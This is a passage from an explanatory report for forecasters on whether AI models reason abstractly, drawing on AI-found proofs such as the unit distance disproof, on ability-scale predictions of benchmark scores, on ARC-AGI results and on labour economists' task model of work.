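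For forecasting, how accurately a model's chain of thought reflects the way it reached its answer matters most where nobody can check the answer directly. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the model found it, but someone using a model to assess job applicants may have only its explanation to judge by. A sensible explanation is weak evidence that the model used sensible criteria. A better test is to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's name, and see whether the assessment changes.

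## New mathematical results as evidence of abstract thought

New proofs have two advantages over puzzle scores as evidence of abstract thought. If nobody had solved the problem before, the model can't have looked up a stored answer the way Block's table does. The subject matter is also abstract. A theorem about every possible network covers infinitely many cases, so no list of examples could establish it.

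It can be hard to tell if a result is new, though. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution himself. Even a new proof may consist mostly of old ideas, so we also need to ask what the model added.

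### Pairs of points one unit apart

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Erdős. The conjecture concerns a question from 1946: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Nine evenly spaced points in a row give 8 pairs that are one unit apart, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large grid of n points gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has neighbours at distance 5 in 12 directions, because you can go five steps straight or three steps one way and four the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Distance 65 occurs in 36 directions. If you shrink a very large grid until a distance of 65 becomes 1, nearly every point has 36 neighbours one unit away, which gives about 18n pairs.

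With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs outgrows any fixed multiple of n, but only slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and specifically that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model proved that this is false for some δ. Its proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that it can be 0.014. A gain this small matters only for enormous sets of points, but the conjecture was about what happens as sets grow without limit.

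The proof starts from a standard description of the grid, in which each point is a single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The extra directions come from factorising numbers such as 5, which equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Once the grid is described as a number system, it's natural to ask whether a different one would give more pairs.

Erdős in effect used one number system and added more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Each system forms a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions and contains many elements of size 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these elements to a point moves it by exactly one unit, even after the lattice is projected onto a plane. Work by Golod and Shafarevich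 in the 1960s guarantees that a suitable sequence of systems exists.

This is abstraction in the ordinary sense, because the proof leaves out the squares of the grid and keeps the algebra. The step was also less obvious than it may sound. Sawin pointed out that with any single number system the method gives roughly the same number of pairs as Erdős's grid, so there was no sign that changing systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks*, had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of using increasingly complicated systems, but he found the idea daunting because it often doesn't work out.

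### Who checked the proof, and what people contributed

The disproof is about as secure as a new mathematical result can be. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, including Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved and soon convinced himself that it was correct. The nine mathematicians then published a shorter version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The translation is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier published results. A separate translation assumes the same two results.

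People chose the problem from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI used to test the model. The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with Codex, another OpenAI system. The nine mathematicians simplified and generalised the argument. Nearly everyone who had worked on the problem believed the conjecture, and according to OpenAI, nobody told the model to look for a counterexample or to use number theory.

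The model also depended on published work, some of which its paper did not cite. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks that a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the model's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. She adds that a single success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong.

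Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that this was what had happened.

Gowers suggested a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find:

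difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. A solver without hints could try all 2^k possible sets, which means 1,024 attempts for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. Gowers would also adjust the measure for hints that are short but surprising. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, and he guessed that the whole set of hints for this problem was fairly short. If so, a model that kept trying and had a wide knowledge of mathematics could succeed without the depth that some other proofs require. He called this wild speculation, and he bet that AI would soon solve problems where success is harder to explain this way.

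Soon afterwards, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved the cycle double cover conjecture: if cutting any one link never splits a network, the network has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. The model took just under an hour with 64 subagents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* confirms that the proof is correct and lists several independent Lean versions. AI's success is therefore not limited to counterexamples. But the proof is only two pages long and starts from a known theorem, so it may also need few hints.

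### Problems with known answers and open problems

Famous successes don't show how often models succeed. The research organisation Epoch AI measures this with FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest set. Epoch also has a set of 68 open Erdős problems, of which AI solved only two within a fixed budget.

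The two results don't conflict. Every Tier 4 problem has a known answer, so existing methods are enough to solve it. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the open problems, and some may need methods that don't exist yet. A model that fails within the computing budget might also succeed with a larger one. Forecasters should therefore treat 97.6 per cent as a measure of skill with existing mathematics, not as an estimate of how many open problems AI could solve.

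### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists many of them, including a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one published family for every eleven problems, though OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

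Most of the results are still OpenAI's own claims. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some of the rest may contain errors. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

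Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model couldn't solve as well. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

Even when Lean verifies a proof, people still have to check that the code states the right theorem. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for moving fluids. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. Two mathematicians who had been working on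 the problem also alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this, but if the mathematicians are right, the result is weaker evidence that the model made the discovery itself.

A similar problem affects OpenAI's October result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed a model's proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium problem. But Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official statement explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof. The Lean checker can't settle that dispute, because it only checks whether the proof is valid, and Woit is questioning whether the theorem meets the problem's requirements.

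On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and reported "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

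### Do models reason only where answers can be checked?

The main objection to treating these results as evidence of general reasoning comes from ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well only where they have ample knowledge and exact feedback, while people are not limited to fields they know. ARC Prize thinks models still depend on training for particular tasks, though they now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks as well as the answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, who believes reasoning models mostly retrieve, gives a similar explanation in Quanta Magazine. He thinks that in fields with exact feedback, which ARC Prize calls verifiable domains, a model can learn what the steps look like and combine them without learning a general method.

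Mathematics meets both of ARC Prize's conditions, so we would expect success there even if the objection is right. But the unit distance proof counts against a stricter version of the objection, that a model can only repeat types of argument it has practised on similar problems. Even experts in geometry were surprised that this part of number theory was useful. Even if the model retrieved the steps, it had to choose and combine them in a way that nobody had before.

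The feedback condition may also be less restrictive than it sounds. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated to Quanta Magazine that the model found the proof without using Lean. It may have learned from exact feedback in training, but it had to judge its own steps while working on this problem. A model that can do that might also reason well where no exact check exists, though the mathematical results don't show whether it can.

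The contrast with people is doubtful, at least for research. Gowers wrote that he didn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail, and Bloom listed familiarity with that theory among the things a person would have needed to find the disproof. People can work out the rules of a strange game with no special knowledge, but they rarely make discoveries in a field they haven't studied. People and models may differ in how much knowledge and practice they need, which is closer to what Chollet's formula measures.

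The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", would be a good test of the knowledge condition. OpenAI's proof of the first half builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten Balabans would have finished that proof by the 1990s. He believes that no comparable earlier work exists for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is a long way off. If a model found one soon, it would be hard to maintain that models need earlier work by others to build on.

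There is much less evidence about work that nobody can check automatically, but the mathematical papers provide some. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the paper is clear or credits the right people, and the models do noticeably worse at writing clearly and giving credit. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the 722 manuscripts AI slop. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

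This fits the objection but isn't strong evidence for it. OpenAI published the manuscripts as raw data and may not have tried hard to make them readable. Opinions also differed. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other authors better. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found one paper impossible to read without AI help, but when she asked GPT-6 Astra to state one part clearly, it pieced together a statement from claims scattered through the text. Bad writing in these papers therefore doesn't show that models can't explain mathematics. A fairer test would be to ask models to explain a proof and then check whether readers could use it.

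### Solving a problem and forming a concept

In all of these cases the model worked on a definite question, and in the best-documented cases people had posed that question. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts that make whole groups of problems easier. When Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a problem closely related to the unit distance problem, they brought new tools into the field, which others used to solve many more problems.

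By that standard, the unit distance proof is a great solution but not a new concept. Bloom thought it had taught mathematicians that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, and he expected some people in the field to be a little disappointed. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to *Remarks*, was more impressed and credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas". These judgments are compatible, since an idea can be original without being useful for anything else.

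Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London has a similar view of the Riemann proof. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, she called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. In her view, mathematics has always been about building and understanding such structures, not only proving results. But human mathematicians also rely on structures that other people built, so relying on them doesn't show that AI can't build its own.

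The best candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She writes that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones people in the field had used. A code here is a way of representing information so that errors show up. She still thought a more natural proof might exist.

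Inventing a mathematical object to get through one proof is more than combining known steps, but less than forming a concept like zero. The code would become such a concept if it helped to solve other problems or showed why the conjecture is true. Apparently nobody had yet understood the proof when Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, although it had a Lean certificate.

The model may also have posed some questions itself. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions it answered were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing a precise question is easier than posing one that other people find important.

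Mathematicians disagree about how long any such limit will last. Litt noted in May that many people in his field work on long programmes of theory rather than single problems, and that AI had so far had minimal effect there, though he didn't expect this to last. Gowers guessed that AI would soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. Other mathematicians will have to judge whether it does, and this will take longer than checking a proof in Lean, because they can recognise a good definition only by using it.

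## What a reasoning score predicts about other tasks

Success at proofs or grid puzzles matters to most forecasters only if it helps them predict how a model will do on other tasks, such as handling insurance claims. Nobody has tested models on more than a small fraction of the tasks people do for a living, so forecasters have to extrapolate from tested tasks to untested ones. How far they can extrapolate depends on whether models that do better on some tasks also tend to do better on others.

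### One general ability or several

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for much of the variation in all their scores. If AI models had a general factor too, we could use their scores on one kind of task to predict their scores on others. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 per cent in mathematics, and 35, 55 and 75 per cent at drafting contracts. If a fourth model scores 90 in mathematics, we can guess that it will score about 85 at contracts. But if the first three had scored 55, 40 and 50 at contracts, the mathematics score would be almost useless for predicting the contract score, and we'd have to test each kind of work separately.

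Two studies done within a few months of each other disagreed on the number of general factors in LLMs. Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, attribute the disagreement to the method, because the factors depend on which models are in the sample and the available models change every few months.

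Even if a single factor explained AI models' scores across tasks, it would be a less reliable guide to how improving one skill affects others than it sounds. Newer and bigger models may be better at most things because their developers improved many things at once. Richer countries have more cars and more dentists, but importing cars doesn't give a country more dentists. Similarly, training a model hard on mathematics may not improve its work on contracts, even if scores on the two have always risen together.

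### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

In a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues rated each question by how much of each ability it demands, estimated each model's level on the same scales, and predicted whether the model would succeed by comparing the two. In a 2025 preprint, they gave the example of a model whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. It will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels short and its surplus in the other three doesn't make up for that.

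The published version uses 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences, everyday knowledge |
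| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, records how often a guess would be wrong. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it is 75 per cent.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, and about one in 1,000 a level 4 question. For example, suppose that all A are B, all D are E, some B are C and no C are D. Working out what follows about A and E (nothing does) might require level 4 in logical reasoning and level 0 in modelling other minds.

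The levels don't always fit the rule of thumb. The paper's example of level 4 in modelling other minds is the Sally–Anne test, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. The right answer is that Sally will look for it where she left it. Most schoolchildren get this right, far more than the one person in 1,000 that the rule of thumb implies for level 4. Zhou and colleagues leave properly calibrating the levels against human success rates to later work. The mismatch matters little for predicting how models will do, provided higher levels are harder for them, but it means we can't read a model's level as a rank among people.

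GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The team then gave the questions to 15 LLMs. Six came from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and five were versions of Meta's Llama 3. The other four were small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. None of the 15 was newer than early 2025. Their overall scores ranged from 10 to 84 per cent.

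A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it would get half the questions right. To estimate the largest Llama's level in natural science, the researchers used the 3,785 questions on which no other demand exceeded the one for natural science. The model got 62 per cent of them right, and its estimated level was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered the score to below 40 per cent but left the level at 4.3. The level is therefore closer than the score to what psychologists call competence.

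### A worked prediction

In the supplement to the paper, Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for turning these levels into a prediction:

chance on one scale = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability))

The chance is 50 per cent if the model's ability equals the demand, and 88 per cent if its ability is two levels higher. The formula then averages the chances across all the scales, along with the chance of guessing correctly.

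The table applies it to one of the small DeepSeek models, using only the three reasoning scales. GSM8K is the set of school arithmetic problems that Apple's researchers altered in *GSM-Symbolic*, and OlymMATH Hard is a set of difficult olympiad problems. The paper describes the demands of OlymMATH Hard only as around 4 and sometimes 5, so the exact values in the table are assumptions.

| | Model's level | GSM8K demand | Chance | OlymMATH Hard demand | Chance |
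|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 5 | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 4 | 57% |
| Learning and abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |
| Average (geometric mean) | | | 96% | | 49% |
| Actual score | | | 90.5% | | 13.3% |

The prediction ranks the two tests correctly but is far too high for the harder one. Averaging is probably part of the reason, because a problem that needs all three abilities goes wrong if any one of them fails. Multiplying the three chances instead gives 88 and 12 per cent, very close to the actual scores. Some of that closeness must be luck, because there are only three scales and the demands are rounded.

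### How accurate the predictions are

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible statistical method, a random forest, trained on the 19 ratings and each model's record of right and wrong answers. They measured how well it predicted success with AUROC, the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a better chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

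| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

"New" means that the method's training data excluded those tasks or whole benchmarks. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates on average, with a typical error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A model's average score also predicts its success rate well on familiar tasks, but it assigns every question the same chance, so it can't separate the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

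*ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, which employs some of the researchers, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88 per cent. This appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o. That score comes from familiar tasks, and it measures how well the method ranks questions rather than how often its predictions are right.

The bottom row of the table shows that much of the predictive power on familiar tasks comes from ratings of how unusual, long or guessable a question is. These three ratings are far less useful on new benchmarks, where the ability and knowledge ratings provide most of the predictive power. This is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that something about a model's abilities carries over to tests it hasn't taken.

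The results are less encouraging for reasoning models, which matter most to forecasters now. Using only the ability and knowledge ratings, the method had an AUROC on new benchmarks of 0.79 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues say the collection has too few very hard questions to challenge the best models, and those models have improved a lot since.

The method also leaves out much of what people do at work. The researchers excluded tasks that need long answers or have several good answers, because these are hard to mark automatically. They also discarded about 12 per cent of the remaining questions because two AI markers didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The scales cover only text, not images, robots or long jobs with tools. They also measure what a model can do, so a capable model that ignores its instructions would still get a high profile today.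 In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors hopes to extend the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do.

A model must answer the questions before it gets a profile, so the method can predict how an existing model will do on a new task but not what next year's models will be able to do. A forecaster could extrapolate the levels from one generation to the next, but that would be a separate prediction with its own uncertainty.

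### Do the scales settle the dispute about reasoning?

Zhou and colleagues argue that many contradictory findings about AI reasoning come from tests with different demands. Their main example is the small DeepSeek model. Someone could cite its score on GSM8K to show that LLMs reason and its score on OlymMATH Hard to show that they don't, though its abilities are the same in both cases. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that AI can reason "but only to a point" and that both sides have been partly right.

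Other examples fit this explanation. SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems that researchers have used to argue that LLMs can reason, mostly requires reasoning at about level 1. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which others have used to argue that they can't, mostly requires levels 4 and 5. Some tests with a reputation for measuring reasoning are hard for other reasons. The DeepSeek model did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, than on the easier half of OlymMATH, although GPQA requires less reasoning, because it requires more knowledge of natural and applied science.

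A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. One in the collection is called Reasoning, and its designers meant it to test spatial and logical reasoning. By the researchers' criteria, it was sensitive to abstraction and to identifying relevant information, but not to spatial or logical reasoning. However, the criteria require a wide range of demands, so a benchmark made up entirely of hard logic problems would fail them too.

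The explanation works well when people disagree because they are looking at different scores, but less well for the experiments with altered problems. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the usual alphabet with a shuffled one, GPT-4 did worse even though the rule stayed the same. On these scales, the new version would presumably get a higher rating for atypicality, which Zhou and colleagues don't count as a demand for reasoning. But the sceptics claim that models reason worse about unfamiliar material, so recording the failure under atypicality describes their point without answering it.

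The supplement similarly attributes the models' collapse on large puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* to the volume of work required. That explanation is easier to accept here, because a taller Tower of Hanoi needs the same rule applied more times.

The ratings also describe the question, not how a model solved it. When o3 reached the right grid with a rule about an accidental feature, it would have got the same credit as a person who saw the intended rule. So a high abstraction level is evidence that a model will succeed on questions that people need abstraction to solve, but only weak evidence that the model uses abstraction itself. Abstraction is also hard to separate from other abilities in this collection, because questions that required a lot of it usually required a lot of logical reasoning and critical thinking too.

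### ARC scores as an early warning

ARC Prize makes a bolder claim about its own tests. It says they signalled the arrival of reasoning models, and then of coding agents, before either had much economic effect. The evidence is fairly good for reasoning models. LLMs had made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 before o3, so o3's high score in December 2024 was a clear sign that something had changed. But OpenAI had already released o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, in September. The score therefore confirmed that the new type of model was important but didn't predict its arrival.

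The case that reasoning scores predict the performance of coding agents is weaker. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising by the end of 2025, but its puzzles involve no software engineering, and anyone interested in coding could have used coding tests instead.

Two successes, chosen in hindsight, also don't show how reliable a warning is, because they leave out the false alarms. Some high scores have had no wider importance. Cognizant's tiny network, for example, did well on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but can do nothing else. A high score seems informative only when a general-purpose model achieves it without much special practice, and ARC Prize itself thinks later models had practised on puzzles of this kind.

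ARC-AGI-3 allows a fairer test of whether gains on its games predict gains in other work, because its scores rose sharply in 2026, before anyone could know the economic result. If they do, AI agents should soon become noticeably better at working in unfamiliar software without instructions. The claim will look much weaker if agents improve mainly at games and at the work their developers already train them for.

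### Opus 5 and the Witness puzzles

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The model had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen before. If its reasoning had improved that much in general, other unfamiliar games should have become easier for it too.

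Guanghan Ning tested whether ARC-AGI-3 results carry over to other tasks, using Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 had been well ahead of the Fable models, which scored around 20 per cent. It also improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

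Results on two of the Witness games suggested a reason. In a puzzle built from common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought we'd expect this if Anthropic had trained the model on data from this type of game. That is possible, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. But Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and Witness can't show what the training data contained.

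Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by much less.

Part of the difference may come from ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, under which halving the number of actions on every level would raise a score of 7.8 per cent to about 31 per cent. Besides using fewer actions, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, but a fourfold rise in score needn't mean a fourfold rise in ability. Unless Witness rewards efficiency in the same way, the same improvement would look smaller there.

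Some of the gain was probably general, and some was probably specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects the general part to grow. He compares these games with coding, where models first mastered simple tests such as HumanEval, then competitions that kept adding new problems, and eventually became useful agents. On that view, narrow training on many different tests slowly adds up to a broad ability. Forecasters should therefore expect a jump on a prominent benchmark to come before the improvement in related work, and to look larger.

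### Astra on a broader index

Forecasters who don't trust a single test often look at an index that combines several. The best known is probably the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra's position on it shows how much an index's rankings depend on the tests it includes.

Astra ranked only third on the index on September 3, 2026, the day it set its ARC-AGI-3 records. Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports an index score of 61 for Astra, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. This looks like a clear case of a reasoning gain that didn't carry over to the index.

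Artificial Analysis then changed the index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49 on version 5. Points on different versions aren't comparable, so Astra's drop from 61 to 57 doesn't mean that it got worse. But the order of the two models also reversed, from a five-point lead for Fable to an eight-point lead for Astra. Differences in the models' settings may explain some of this, since Buntz gives neither the settings nor the version of the index. Even so, the September ranking is now poor evidence that Astra's abilities are narrow, and the later ranking is no better as evidence that they are broad.

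A total can also hide large differences between its parts, so the model with the highest total may not be the best one for a particular job. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 5 with 59 points, but it came first on only four of the nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis, it was worse at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 working in Anthropic's coding tool, and worse at knowledge work than Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

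### Which abilities improve together

The ability profiles show this unevenness in more detail, though for older models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason raised logical and quantitative ability even in small models. A small reasoning model could therefore be good at working through a problem but lack the facts it needed.

Reasoning models were also better at identifying relevant information and at modelling other minds. Developers train these models largely on mathematics and code, so this is some evidence that gains in reasoning spread to other abilities. The evidence isn't strong, because the estimates for modelling other minds rest on only 343 questions, as most benchmarks in the collection didn't test that ability.

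Open-ended work may be the hardest to predict from these scores. Buntz describes a preprint in which AI agents had six days and a $3,000 budget to do research on their own. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Reviewers rejected their papers. A forecaster who had only tested these skills separately would have been too optimistic, just as averaging the chances in the worked example overestimated the score on olympiad problems.

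To forecast AI's effect on a particular job, it would be better to start with the work itself than with a general reasoning score. A forecaster could take a sample of real insurance claims, rate the abilities each one requires, and identify those that current models are most likely to lack. If the difficult part is the arithmetic, better reasoning models will probably help soon. If it is recognizing when a customer's story doesn't make sense, or knowing which of the firm's unwritten rules applies, a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 is much weaker evidence that models will help.

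## How the answer enters forecasts of work and of general AI

Labour economists already base their forecasts on the work itself. In the best-known version of this approach, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. Their answer depended on an assumption about what machines can't do. Forecasts of general AI depend on similar assumptions, though forecasters don't always state them.

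### The task model of work

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces something and a skill as something a worker can do. The distinction lets economists notice when a job keeps its title but changes its content.

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that somebody has programmed. Whether a task is routine doesn't depend on how hard people find it. Working out a payroll is routine. In 2003, reading a scrawled cheque was not routine, although most adults could do it, because nobody could write down the rules for recognising bad handwriting. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this difficulty in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

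The model assumes that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones, and that neither kind of task can fully replace the other. It also assumes that more routine work makes nonroutine work more productive, as when a faster search of past cases improves a lawyer's argument. In symbols:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of nonroutine work. The model adds routine labour and computers together because its firms don't care which does a routine task. So no firm will pay a person more for a unit of routine work than it costs to have a computer do it. Nonroutine labour multiplies the rest, so it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them.

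Suppose β is 0.5 and the price of a unit of computing falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With that β, the routine and nonroutine wages always multiply to 0.25, so when the routine wage halves, the nonroutine wage doubles. Suppose also that two workers, Ana and Ben, can each do three units of routine work a day. If they do nonroutine work instead, Ana can do two units a day and Ben can do one.

| | Computing costs 0.50 | Computing costs 0.25 |
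|---|---|---|
| Wage for a unit of routine work | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Wage for a unit of nonroutine work | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ana's best daily pay | 1.50 (routine) | 2.00 (nonroutine) |
| Ben's best daily pay | 1.50 (routine) | 1.00 (nonroutine) |

Both switch, but Ana then earns a third more and Ben a third less. So the model implied that computers would be good for people who do well at what computers can't do, not for everyone.

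Now suppose a machine could also do nonroutine work, at 0.60 a unit. Nobody would still pay Ana 1.00, so her two units would bring in at most 1.20, less than she earned at the start. The optimistic half of the forecast therefore depends on machines being unable to do nonroutine tasks, or doing them only at a high price.

Autor and colleagues tested the model on American data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine cognitive work, and the change was concentrated in industries that adopted computers quickly. The change was small in the 1960s, before most of those industries had computers. It appeared at every level of education, so better schooling can't be the main explanation. The researchers estimated that the model could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

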